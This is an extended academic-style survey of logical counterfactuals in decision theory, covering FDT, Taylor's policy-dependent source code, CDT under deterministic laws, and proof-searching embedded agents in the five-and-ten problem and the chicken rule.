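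Suppose a second program runs the van's program and returns the other route. Subjunctive dependence is defined as a relation between two systems that compute the same function, so the definition excludes this program, which computes a different one. But its answer depends on the van's as much as an exact copy's does. If the van's program had returned "tunnel", the second program should have returned "bridge". A predictor could use it as well as a copy, provided that she knew to reverse the answer. The important relation is that we can work out one answer from the other, and a graph can represent this with an arrow from the original output to the reversed one.

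Unrelated arithmetic should stay fixed when an agent supposes a different output. She cannot complete the calculation unless 0.99 × $1,000,000 is still $990,000. But "unrelated" is harder to define when two programs share some of their mathematics, as the van's program and the billing program do.

Schwarz also asks whether, when FDT returns different actions for two problems, we can change its output for the first and hold its output for the second fixed. Suppose that order 119, which is 7 × 17, also goes over the bridge, and that the tunnel will be flooded on the day of that order. If supposing f(91) = "tunnel" also sends order 119 through the tunnel, the flood counts against taking the tunnel with order 91. Schwarz objects that FDT would then sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

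The formal definition of FDT seems to treat each input separately, because the agent intervenes on the output for one particular set of beliefs and observations. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a connection between inputs in one of their own examples. An agent would value getting fit at $1,000,000 but gains $1,000 each time she skips the gym. They argue that she should go this week because her decision next week will be similar, so if she goes now she should assume that she will keep going. Her beliefs next week will be at least slightly different, since she will know that a week has passed. The argument therefore works only if changing one output also changes the outputs for similar inputs, and it needs an account of which differences between inputs are relevant.

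Supposing a different output for everyone who uses FDT causes other problems. In an example from Schwarz, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position holds his father's decision fixed, does not have children, and has a much better life.

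In other cases FDT may change too little. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English. The prediction then looks merely correlated with the agent's choice, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this, and that FDT therefore fails to recommend taking one box, the verdict that was supposed to motivate it.

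Several people who replied to him accept taking two boxes in such cases. If the prediction rests only on your nationality, your choice doesn't affect it. Demski adds that the tendency may have a cause that works through people's reasoning. For example, a tenth of Scots might take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If you are one of them and suppose that you had taken one box, you might have to suppose that the others had too. He admits that changing the choices of a tenth of Scots may not be enough to alter the prediction.

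With Newcomb's payoffs, however, even a weak connection can matter. Suppose an agent assigns probability r to the prediction changing with her output, and 1 − r to it staying fixed. If she expects to take one box, taking two is worth r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × $991,000. This is less than the $990,000 she expects from one box when r is greater than about 0.1%. The threshold is the same if she expects to take two boxes. On these figures, she should take one box unless she is almost sure that the predictor's method does not depend on her function.

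This helps with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process that makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in box B. Tiny changes can make the process more and more like a predictor, and at some point FDT's recommendation must switch from two boxes to one. He finds it implausible that such a small change should matter so much. Demski and another commenter, Vaniver, reply that sudden switches are normal when an agent picks the best option. If the price of one hotel rises a penny at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to another.

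The hotel reply is incomplete because the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches, whereas the value of taking two boxes would jump from $991,000 to $11,000 if dependence were all or nothing. If the probability of dependence rises gradually instead, the two options are equally good at the switch, as they are with the hotels. But then we have to say what the agent is uncertain about, which again requires an account of when one process depends on another.

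### The missing account

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning. Ideally, they would define an operation that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's probabilities to reflect a scenario in which that sentence is true. The agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define this operation, so they give the agent a graph that already shows how changing one logical fact affects everything else. Researchers have worked out how to discover causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

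Defenders of FDT reply that an FDT agent does not need to evaluate every counterpossible. She only has to work out, for example, whether a particular predictor would have foreseen something else if her algorithm had returned a different answer. Such questions may be easier, and people already handle them fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting their behavior.

This reply is strongest in cases like Newcomb's problem, where the description specifies what the predictor models. Once we have changed the agent's output and the prediction, the rest is ordinary causal reasoning about a person who puts money in a box. The reply is weaker for near copies, similar decisions on different days and correlations with nationality, because the hard part in those cases is deciding whether the prediction changes at all.

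Kocurek suggests that we may not need a single ordering of worlds or a single graph that works for every case. Artificial agents could learn which graphs lead to the most valuable choices in a range of typical situations. Their designers cannot check what would have happened if f had returned something else, but they could test a graph by its results. But this test requires agreement on how to measure results. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a graph that leads agents to take one box does better if we count all the agents who face the predictor, and worse if we count only those who already see the million.

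MacAskill doubts that even the simple cases have the answers FDT needs. He tries to imagine the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so either mathematics as a whole is radically different there or every statement is true. In both cases he pictures a world without atoms or electrons, and therefore without anything of value. If supposing a different output of FDT leads to such a world, the supposition doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

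Baron and colleagues handled the same difficulty in the cicada case by cutting most of the links between arithmetic and the physical world. FDT can likewise keep only the links from f to the agent and to whatever models her. The supposed world then has atoms and boxes again, but the agent is no longer looking for the closest world in any general sense. She chooses in advance which links to cut, and MacAskill could ask what makes her choice correct.

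Demski replied that CDT has a similar problem, because if physics is mathematics, supposing a different physical event also means supposing different mathematics. Another commenter answered that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. The change may break the laws of physics, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more modest point that a deterministic CDT agent can take only one action, yet does well to imagine taking others. They see no principled reason to allow this for actions and forbid it for functions. Their comparison fits an agent's sense of control better than it fits the logic, because a different action is logically possible, while a different output of the same function is not.

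Schwarz asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition, since the agent could instead suppose that she was the kind of person who chooses differently. She would then not have to consider the closest world where arithmetic fails, but she would still have to decide whose choices change with hers.

### Which algorithm a physical process runs

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which processes run the agent's algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that looks the same but puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses the sign of the result, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only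 in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and that we choose how to interpret them. By the same reasoning, whether the predictor ran your algorithm would depend on our interpretation, and so would FDT's recommendation.

One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate each answer of one into an answer of the other. An agent whose predictor runs a simulation that outputs French words can compare "one box" together with "une boîte" against "two boxes" together with "deux boîtes", without deciding whether the two programs are really the same. This is a good reply to the calculator example, because on either reading of the minus sign, a different sum on one calculator would go with a correspondingly different display on the other, as with the program that returns the opposite route.

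It does not deal with MacAskill's further point that there may be too many translations. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states. Many such mappings usually exist, so a single process may run many algorithms at once. MacAskill supposes that some part of the United States economy happens to match the FDT algorithm under one of these mappings. If the agent supposes a different output, she must also suppose that the economy is different, as well as the prediction, and this may alter the value of her options for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

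Demski thinks that we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which systems are conscious, if consciousness depends on what a system computes. This argument has no force for someone who rejects that view of consciousness. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of computation must not imply that every system runs every algorithm, and he regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to giving such an account.

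A natural restriction would be to accept only translations that work for many inputs and that someone could write down before learning what the agent decides. A simulation that answers in French would pass, because a short dictionary translates all its answers. If someone instead ran the agent's program and then labelled economic events to fit, the labels would fail, because they would not help anyone predict the agent's next decision. The restriction excludes the most contrived copies, but it leaves open how accurate a translation must be, and over how many inputs, before a near copy's answer should change with the agent's.

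## Supposing a different program or different laws instead

FDT requires an agent to suppose that a function returned something it could not have returned. Several authors replace this with a supposition that could have been true, such as that the agent had a different program. The agent no longer has to reason about an impossibility, but she still has to decide what else would have been different. Causal decision theorists face a similar choice about the laws of nature. If the past and the laws together determine what an agent does, she can suppose that she did something else only by also supposing that the past or the laws were different.

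### Two readings of "my decision algorithm"

The supposition "my decision algorithm returned 'two boxes'" has the same ambiguity as the supposition that the van's program returned "tunnel". If we write f for the function that the agent actually uses, and f̂ for whichever function she uses, which can vary from world to world, the two readings that Kocurek separates are:

- **f(x) = "two boxes".** This is impossible if f in fact returns "one box".
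- **f̂(x) = "two boxes".** This could have been true, because she might have used a different function.

Kocurek thinks the possible reading is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, because if the agent had used a different function, the predictor would have modelled that function instead.

Copies of a program are harder to handle this way. Suppose the van's dispatcher and the rival firm each bought f from the same supplier. If the dispatcher had installed a program that returns "tunnel" for order 91, the rival's copy would still have returned "bridge". Similarly, an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin can't assume that her twin would have had a different function just because she did. FDT's argument for cooperating therefore requires either the impossible reading or an assumption about how the twins came to have the same function.

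Kocurek argues that the impossible reading matters only if the agent is certain that she would have used the same function whatever it returned. He calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. If P(s || A) is the probability that s would hold if A were so, the condition is, for each option a:

P(f̂ = f || f̂(x) = a) = P(f̂ = f || f(x) = a) = 1

In words, the agent is certain that she would still have used f if whatever function she uses had returned a, and also if f itself had returned a. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then assign every option the same value:

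1. Suppose that f̂(x) = a. The agent is certain that f̂ would still be f, so she is also certain that f(x) would be a.
2. Suppose instead that f(x) = a. By the same reasoning, she is certain that f̂(x) would be a.
3. Each supposition makes the other certain, so every state has the same probability under both.

An agent who meets the condition therefore can't avoid the impossible supposition by choosing the possible reading, because that reading leads her back to it.

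People rarely meet the condition. Few of us know which function describes our decision-making, and someone who imagines having taken both boxes may reasonably think she would have been reasoning differently. Kocurek allows exceptions, such as a person who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain that he would follow his favourite theory whatever it recommended. He finds the condition more reasonable for a program with access to its source code.

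However, a program can read its own code and still fail the condition. From the code it learns that it *actually* runs f, but the condition requires it to remain certain of this while supposing a different output. The van's program could know that it is f and still think that if the van's program had returned "tunnel", the dispatcher would have installed a different program. If it also knows that f returns "bridge", the first probability in the condition is 0, not 1.

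### Letting the code vary with the policy

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor (2020) argues that a program should reason in roughly this way. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. It remembers having been able to take Y instead, but a world where A returns Y for those observations is logically incoherent, and Taylor doubts that anyone could give a satisfactory account of such worlds.

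Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before it acts, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can use plain conditionals such as "if I take Y, the result will be Q" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took X, all its conditionals about Y are true, whatever Q is, because it did not take Y. Neither the robot nor anyone else who knows what it did can then use them to judge whether X was a good choice.

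One commenter replied that this relativity is harmless because the agent who knows more is more right. But the extra knowledge makes every conditional about Y true, so the better-informed agent is less able to compare X with Y. A program that can read its own code may end up in this position before it acts if it works out its output too early.

Taylor prefers her second alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy assigns an action to every possible history of observations. A program implements only one policy, so if the robot's policy had been to take Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would not have been A. Assuming that it sees its code correctly, it would then have seen different code, say B, and taken whatever action its policy assigned to seeing B. Taylor concludes that the robot should compare whole policies, letting the code it would have seen vary with them, rather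 than ask what would have happened if it had taken Y after seeing A.

Supposing a different program means giving up the usual assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it did earlier. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepts that the changes extend back in time until they end in, for example, different laws, initial conditions or random events. Demski objected that this only pushes the problems further back. Taylor answered that her theory is unfinished but doesn't face the contradiction that is an obstacle to any theory of logical counterfactuals.

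Taylor also concedes that the supposition does not determine which program the robot would have had. Another commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as a version of her proposal that changes the code as little as possible. She warns, however, that some ways of inserting special cases are "stupid" and that a decision problem could penalize them.

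Demski's main objection is that a world where the agent has a different program may be a poor guide to this one. Suppose an agent has often chosen between a left path that pays $10 and a right path that pays $5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such a program is most likely to exist in a very different world. If the agent thinks the right path there has a 10% chance of paying $100 and a 90% chance of paying $5, it values going right at $14.50, so it goes right and receives $5.

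Demski sketched how this could happen repeatedly. For each number N, there is a program with a built-in exception that makes it go right once it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are very rewarding, the agent can expect to find an exception that belongs to one of those worlds by about N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it is tempted to imitate the program with that exception, so it never learns to go left consistently. Demski admitted that he was being loose about how such an agent would reason.

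Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program that always picks the best option goes right when left is obviously best, and more natural to suppose that the agent has some other kind of program. That may be more natural, but the agent wants to know what payoff it would get by going right in its actual surroundings, so it has to hold the payoffs fixed while supposing different code. Requiring a consistent world doesn't ensure this, since worlds with different payoffs are also consistent. Taylor expects her approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

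### Forgetting what the agent knows about itself

Leong makes a related proposal in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that is more explicit about what to hold fixed. Instead of supposing that f(x) = b, he supposes that the agent has another function f′, where f′(x) = b and f′ otherwise resembles f. He then substitutes f′ for f in every process that subjunctively depends on f, so the rival's copy of the van's program changes too, even if the rival bought it independently. But Leong does not yet specify how closely f′ must resemble f, and his proposal, like FDT, requires knowing in advance which processes depend on f.

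Sometimes only one action is consistent with what the agent knows. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million must be someone who takes one box. Leong proposes that we erase information until several consistent possibilities remain. If we erase both what the agent will do and the fact that box B is full, there are two:

- The agent sees a full box B, takes only that box and receives $1,000,000.
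- The agent sees an empty box B, takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

Taking one box is then better. Leong notes, however, that an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million can never see it. The predictor therefore has to work out how such an agent would respond to an input that *represents* a full box.

Erasing too much creates another problem. In Leong's example, an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, taking one box no longer has a single value, because different agents who take it go on to make different choices. To avoid this, Leong compares policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that starts by taking one box yields $1,002,000, and the best that starts by taking both yields $10,001,000.

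Leong acknowledges that erasing what the agent sees in the transparent-box case changes whose reward we care about, from the agent who sees the million to whoever reaches the end of the problem. Critics of FDT reject this change, so the erasure cannot show them that the agent should take one box.

A drawback of this approach is that a program that can read its own code must ignore some of what it has read. A program that chooses between $5 and $10 and knows that it always takes the larger amount has only one consistent option. Leong would have it forget this fact and consider every probability with which it might take the $5. He says that there is no decision problem if we cannot find any information to remove that would leave several consistent options.

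### The past, the laws and the choice

Laws of nature are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one time match at all times. If the laws are deterministic, they and your past determine your choice, much as the van's program and the order number determine its route. Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) describes the difficulty this creates for causal decision theory (CDT). If you raise your arm, that might be evidence that your twin raised theirs yesterday, or evidence about the laws. You have no causal control over what your twin did or over the laws, so CDT seems to require you to hold both fixed. But if you hold the whole past and the laws fixed, you cannot consistently suppose that you did anything other than what you actually did.

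Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, expresses the difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
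4. If several things would be true under a supposition, then whatever they jointly make necessary would be true under it as well.

If the laws are deterministic, the initial conditions and the absence of any violation of those laws together guarantee every actual truth. So by claims 1, 2 and 4, every actual truth would still have been true if you had chosen differently, which contradicts claim 3.

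Lewis gives up claim 1. On his account, the closest worlds where you choose differently match ours until shortly before the choice, when a small miracle, an event that violates the actual laws, changes what you choose. Cian Dorr gives up claim 2 instead. On his account, if you had chosen differently, the actual laws would still have held, but the past would have differed microscopically all the way back to the beginning.

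Arif Ahmed has used bets to argue that both answers make CDT give bad advice. In Gallow's version of the bet against Lewis, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are no miracles, and you must choose one of two bets:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet a, but if Lewis is right about counterfactuals, CDT recommends bet b. If you take bet a, you win $10, and if you had taken bet b, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take bet b, you win $1, and if you had taken bet a, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Bet b looks better by $1 in both cases, so if you follow CDT, you win $1 instead of $10. If Dorr is right, a bet on the initial conditions has the same result.

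Ahmed's own example needs no certainty about the laws. A scientist must endorse or deny a deterministic system of laws, L, and cares only about being right. She is almost sure that L is true. On Lewis's account, however, if she would be right to endorse L, then she would also be right to deny it:

- Suppose that she endorses L and is right. If she had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct.
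- Suppose that she denies L but would have been right to endorse it. L is then true at the closest worlds where she endorses it, and those worlds match ours until just before her choice. If L were true here as well, she would have endorsed it here too. She did not, so L is actually false and her denial is correct.

Denying L is therefore at least as likely to be right as endorsing it, and CDT permits her to deny a theory she is almost sure is true.

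A program that has read its own code can get the same bets wrong. Suppose the program is certain that its code is A and has to choose between bets a and b, which now pay according to whether its code is A. If it evaluates each bet as CDT does, and assumes that it would have had different code if it had chosen differently, it again values bet b $1 more than bet a. A program that instead supposes a hardware fault, the counterpart of Lewis's miracle, makes the same mistake when it bets on whether its hardware works. This calculation does not apply directly to Taylor's agent, which compares policies rather than single acts after reading its code.

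### Laws that stay fixed

Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, try to repair CDT so that the laws do not vary with your choice. (This Williamson is not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism.) Their first repair adds impossible worlds. Suppose that L and the past determine that the scientist endorses L. At the closest world where she denies L, the past is the same and L is still true, so she is wrong. That world is impossible, but it may be closer to ours than possible worlds with different laws or a different past, so the repair violates the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition.

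Williamson and Sandgren also assume that a world is farther away the more impossibilities it contains. Otherwise, the closest world where the scientist doesn't endorse L might be one where she both endorses it and doesn't, and so still wins. Schwarz worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. They answer that the value depends on which outcomes hold at the impossible world, and they accept that closure fails.

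An agent that knows its own code could use this repair to hold its program, the laws and the past fixed while supposing a different output. But it would then be supposing something impossible again, which Taylor and Leong had hoped to avoid. It also would not reach FDT's verdicts, because past predictions would stay fixed.

Williamson and Sandgren's second repair uses only possible worlds. It interprets the scientist's bet as a bet on whether *the actual world* obeys L, with "the actual world" as a rigid designator. If she had chosen differently, she would have been in a world with a miracle, but our world would still have obeyed L. A program could similarly bet on whether the code it actually runs is A. Supposing that it returned another output would then not change whether it wins the bet, but the repair does not specify what else would have been different.

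If the bet is taken to concern whichever world results from the choice, Williamson and Sandgren reply that this is not a genuine decision. They require that the facts about what each act would lead to do not depend on which act you choose, and this bet violates that requirement. On this version of their theory, CDT gives no advice about it.

They also consider Dorr's account, which keeps the laws fixed without using impossible worlds. They object that on this account, a scientist who is almost sure that the universe was once in a particular state could deny it for the same reason that Lewis's scientist could deny L. Dorr thinks it is harmless to say that microscopic details of the distant past would have been different, but that does not make it rational to bet against one's beliefs about them.

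### Ignoring outcomes that cannot happen

Holding the laws fixed creates a second problem. Suppose a physicist tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she will not endorse it. Her confidence in L has not changed, so under the repaired CDT she should still endorse it, even though she now knows that she will endorse L only if it is false.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, therefore distinguish relevant from irrelevant counterfactuals. Their selective theory ignores any outcome that the agent knows would violate the actual laws, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If K ranges over the states and D is the set of outcomes of act a that she knows to be law-violating, the value of a is:

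Σ P(K | not-D) × V(a, K)

In one of Ahmed's examples, you must choose between two bets on P, a claim about the past and the laws. You know that you are determined to take bet 2 if P is true and bet 1 if P is false.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $2 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, so CDT recommends it when the truth of P is held fixed. But you can take bet 1 only if P is false, and then you lose $1. The selective theory excludes the $10 win and the $10 loss because you know that neither can happen. That leaves losing $1 on bet 1 or winning $2 on bet 2, so the theory recommends bet 2.

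The theory was supposed to preserve CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always recommends taking two boxes. It might not when the predictor is perfect. If the agent knows that the laws rule out a mistaken prediction, the theory should ignore the outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two, so the theory recommends taking one.

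An agent that already knows its own output faces a more basic difficulty. If the van's program is certain that the laws and its code make it return "bridge", then every outcome in which it returns "tunnel" violates the laws, so there is no probability left to rescale and the formula assigns no value to "tunnel". The selective theory works only if each option is consistent with some state that the agent has not ruled out.

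### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow keeps claims 1 and 2 and gives up claim 4. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models like the graph of the forest fire, and he counts a model as correct only if every combination of values for its variables is possible. One model has variables for your choice, whether there is a miracle, and how much you win. Your choice does not influence whether there is a miracle, so if you had taken bet b, there would still have been no miracle and you would have won $1. CDT therefore recommends bet a. A second model replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial conditions, and CDT then makes the same recommendation for a bet on the past.

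No correct model can include your choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because you could not choose differently given the same initial conditions and no miracle. Gallow's account therefore does not determine whether, if you had chosen differently, there would have been a miracle or different initial conditions. If bets a and b pay according to whether the initial conditions are as you believe *and* there is no miracle, his account does not settle which bet CDT recommends.

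Gallow does not regard this as a counterexample to CDT, because he is unsure what you should do. He uses an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson to show that you can control a combination without controlling either part, though this may seem obviously impossible. In the example, you could flip a coin but do not. No choice of yours would have ensured that it landed heads, and none would have ensured that it landed tails. So you do not control whether "the coin does not land heads" is true, or whether "the coin does not land tails" is true. But you do control whether both are true, because both are true if you leave the coin alone and one is false if you flip it.

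Similar questions arise for the van's computer. If it had printed "tunnel" for order 91, would it still have been running f, and would its hardware still have worked? With Gallow's method, the answer to each can be yes in a separate model, since a fault could make a computer running f print "tunnel", and a computer with sound hardware could print "tunnel" if it ran a different program. The method gives no answer to both questions together, because f on sound hardware must print "bridge". An agent that has read its code and trusts its hardware needs that joint answer.

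## Agents that search for proofs about their own actions

An agent that can read both its own program and the program that runs its surroundings can use proofs to choose an action. For each action, it supposes that it takes that action and derives the payoff from the two programs. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Both programs stay fixed, so nobody has to draw a graph or list the agent's copies. But the agent's actual choice also follows from the programs, so the agent may be able to prove that it will not take some action. From that, it can prove any claim about what the action would pay.

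### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show the danger with a very easy choice. An agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about the money. It is an embedded agent, which means that it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant therefore write one program, U, for the world and another, A, for the agent, and let each refer to the text of the other. If "A = 5" means that the agent returns 5, and "U = 5" means that the world pays $5, the programs are roughly these:

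```
World U:
  if A = 10, pay 10
  if A = 5, pay 5

Agent A:
  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds one with x greater than y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10
```

If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though U plainly pays $5 for taking the $5 and $10 for taking the $10. The agent would take the $10 by default if it found no proof with x greater than y, but with a long enough search it always finds one.

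The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that the agent's proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), and let □P now mean that PA proves P, rather than that P is necessary. Löb's theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Anyone who trusts PA believes that any given sentence is true if PA proves it, so it is surprising that PA can prove this only for sentences it proves anyway. If P is a contradiction, □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

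The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P". PA can also check the proof of S, so it proves "S is provable". It therefore proves P. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. If PA also proves □P → P, it can combine the two and get □S → P. But that is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
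4. PA can check this proof too, so it proves □S, and with □S → P it proves P.

For the agent, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". We can reason in PA about the two programs as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the agent's search.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, since 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
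4. The agent does not return 10. A plain conditional with a false antecedent is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Strictly, "provable" here means "provable within the agent's search limit". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length applies here when the limit is high enough.

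Each of these steps is correct, and P is true because the agent does return 5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because it shows that taking the $10 pays nothing only by relying on the fact that the agent does not take it. The agent cannot correct the error by thinking for longer, because it finds the proof only if it searches for long enough.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT. In the example, somebody else gives the agent a proof that a certain action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can provide a spurious proof that passes this check, so accepting only valid proofs does not protect the agent.

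### The plain conditional and vacuism

The problem is that the arrow is a material conditional. Once the agent has returned 5, "A = 10 → U = 0" is true, but so are "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000". PA can prove "A = 10 → U = 10" from the text of U alone. Together with "A = 10 → U = 0", this implies that the agent does not return 10. The agent never draws this conclusion, because its program makes it act as soon as it finds a proof with x greater than y.

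Vacuism also makes a counterfactual true whatever its consequent, but only when the antecedent is impossible and not merely false. Nobody struck Ann's match, so the material conditional "Ann struck the match → the match turned to gold" is true. Vacuists can still deny the counterfactual that the match would have turned to gold if she had struck it, because she could have struck it.

But a false claim about what A returns is impossible, as it was with the van's program. So if vacuism is correct, replacing → with □→ in the agent's search doesn't help. Line 4 of the derivation would still hold, because the supposition that A returns 10 would be impossible.

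A non-vacuist can reject line 4 for counterfactuals, but must then supply rules for proving counterfactuals, which PA does not contain. The two kinds of agent also go wrong differently. The van's program could not use true counterfactuals about the tunnel to choose an arrival time, since they favoured every time equally, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem finds one true conditional about the $10 and makes it true by acting on it.

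People do not seem to have this problem. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", which is an odd prediction, but they still rank the $5 lower. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, the better option. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we do not understand what people do when they choose the larger sum. They are not worried that future machines will take the smaller sum because they have inferred their own actions.

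### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known repair makes the agent contradict any proof about what it will not do. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev's agent, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, works like this:

1. If the agent's theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately. They call this playing chicken with the universe.
2. Otherwise, look for a provable payoff for each action.
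3. Take the action with the highest proved payoff.

The agent has an oracle for the halting problem, which lets it check whether a sentence has a proof. Its world is a program for Newcomb's problem that runs the agent twice. The first run decides whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000, and the second decides which boxes the agent takes.

If the theory proves only truths, step 1 never applies. A proof that the agent does not take some action would make the agent take an action the theory had ruled out, so the theory would have proved something false. The theory therefore cannot rule out any of the agent's actions in advance.

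This rule prevents spurious payoffs in Newcomb's problem. From the world's program alone, the theory proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking two pays $1,000. If it also proved that taking one box pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box, which the theory cannot do. So the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box, as FDT recommends. The rule also blocks the derivation in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, together with the obvious proof that it pays $10, implies that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would respond by taking it, so line 2 fails and Löb's theorem does not apply.

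The rule hides the agent's choice from its own theory without telling it which conditionals describe what an action would bring about. Fallenstein found a case where this is not enough. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays nothing. If PA proves only truths, the chicken rule ensures that there is no such proof, so action 1 would pay 10. But PA can reason as follows:

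1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Either it is playing chicken, or it has proved that action 1 pays 10.
2. If it is playing chicken, PA has proved that the agent does not take action 1, so the action pays nothing.
3. If it has proved that action 1 pays 10, PA has proved "if the agent takes action 1, then PA does not rule out action 1". So if we add "the agent takes action 1" to PA as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
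4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is then inconsistent. This means that PA does rule out action 1, so the action again pays nothing.

PA therefore proves that action 1 yields nothing, and the agent settles for 5. The chicken rule does not prevent this, because the proof never shows that the agent will not take action 1.

### Choosing the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their first agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent looks for any proof of what both actions pay and takes the better action. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove from U.

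This success depends on the world being simple. Suppose we replace U with a program that pays the same amounts but is much harder to analyse. The proof of the correct payoffs becomes longer, but the spurious proof barely grows, because it doesn't require working out what the world does with an output of 10. The shortest proof will then be spurious. An agent that knows its search order can also use that to predict its own choice, which is how spurious proofs arise.

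In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein order the search by payoff instead of proof length. Their agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each action in turn for a PA proof that the action leads to that outcome, and takes the first action that has one. If no action does, it moves on to the next outcome.

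Suppose this agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 3. It finds none, because cooperating never yields 3 and if the agent defects, so does the copy. It then looks for a proof that an action yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

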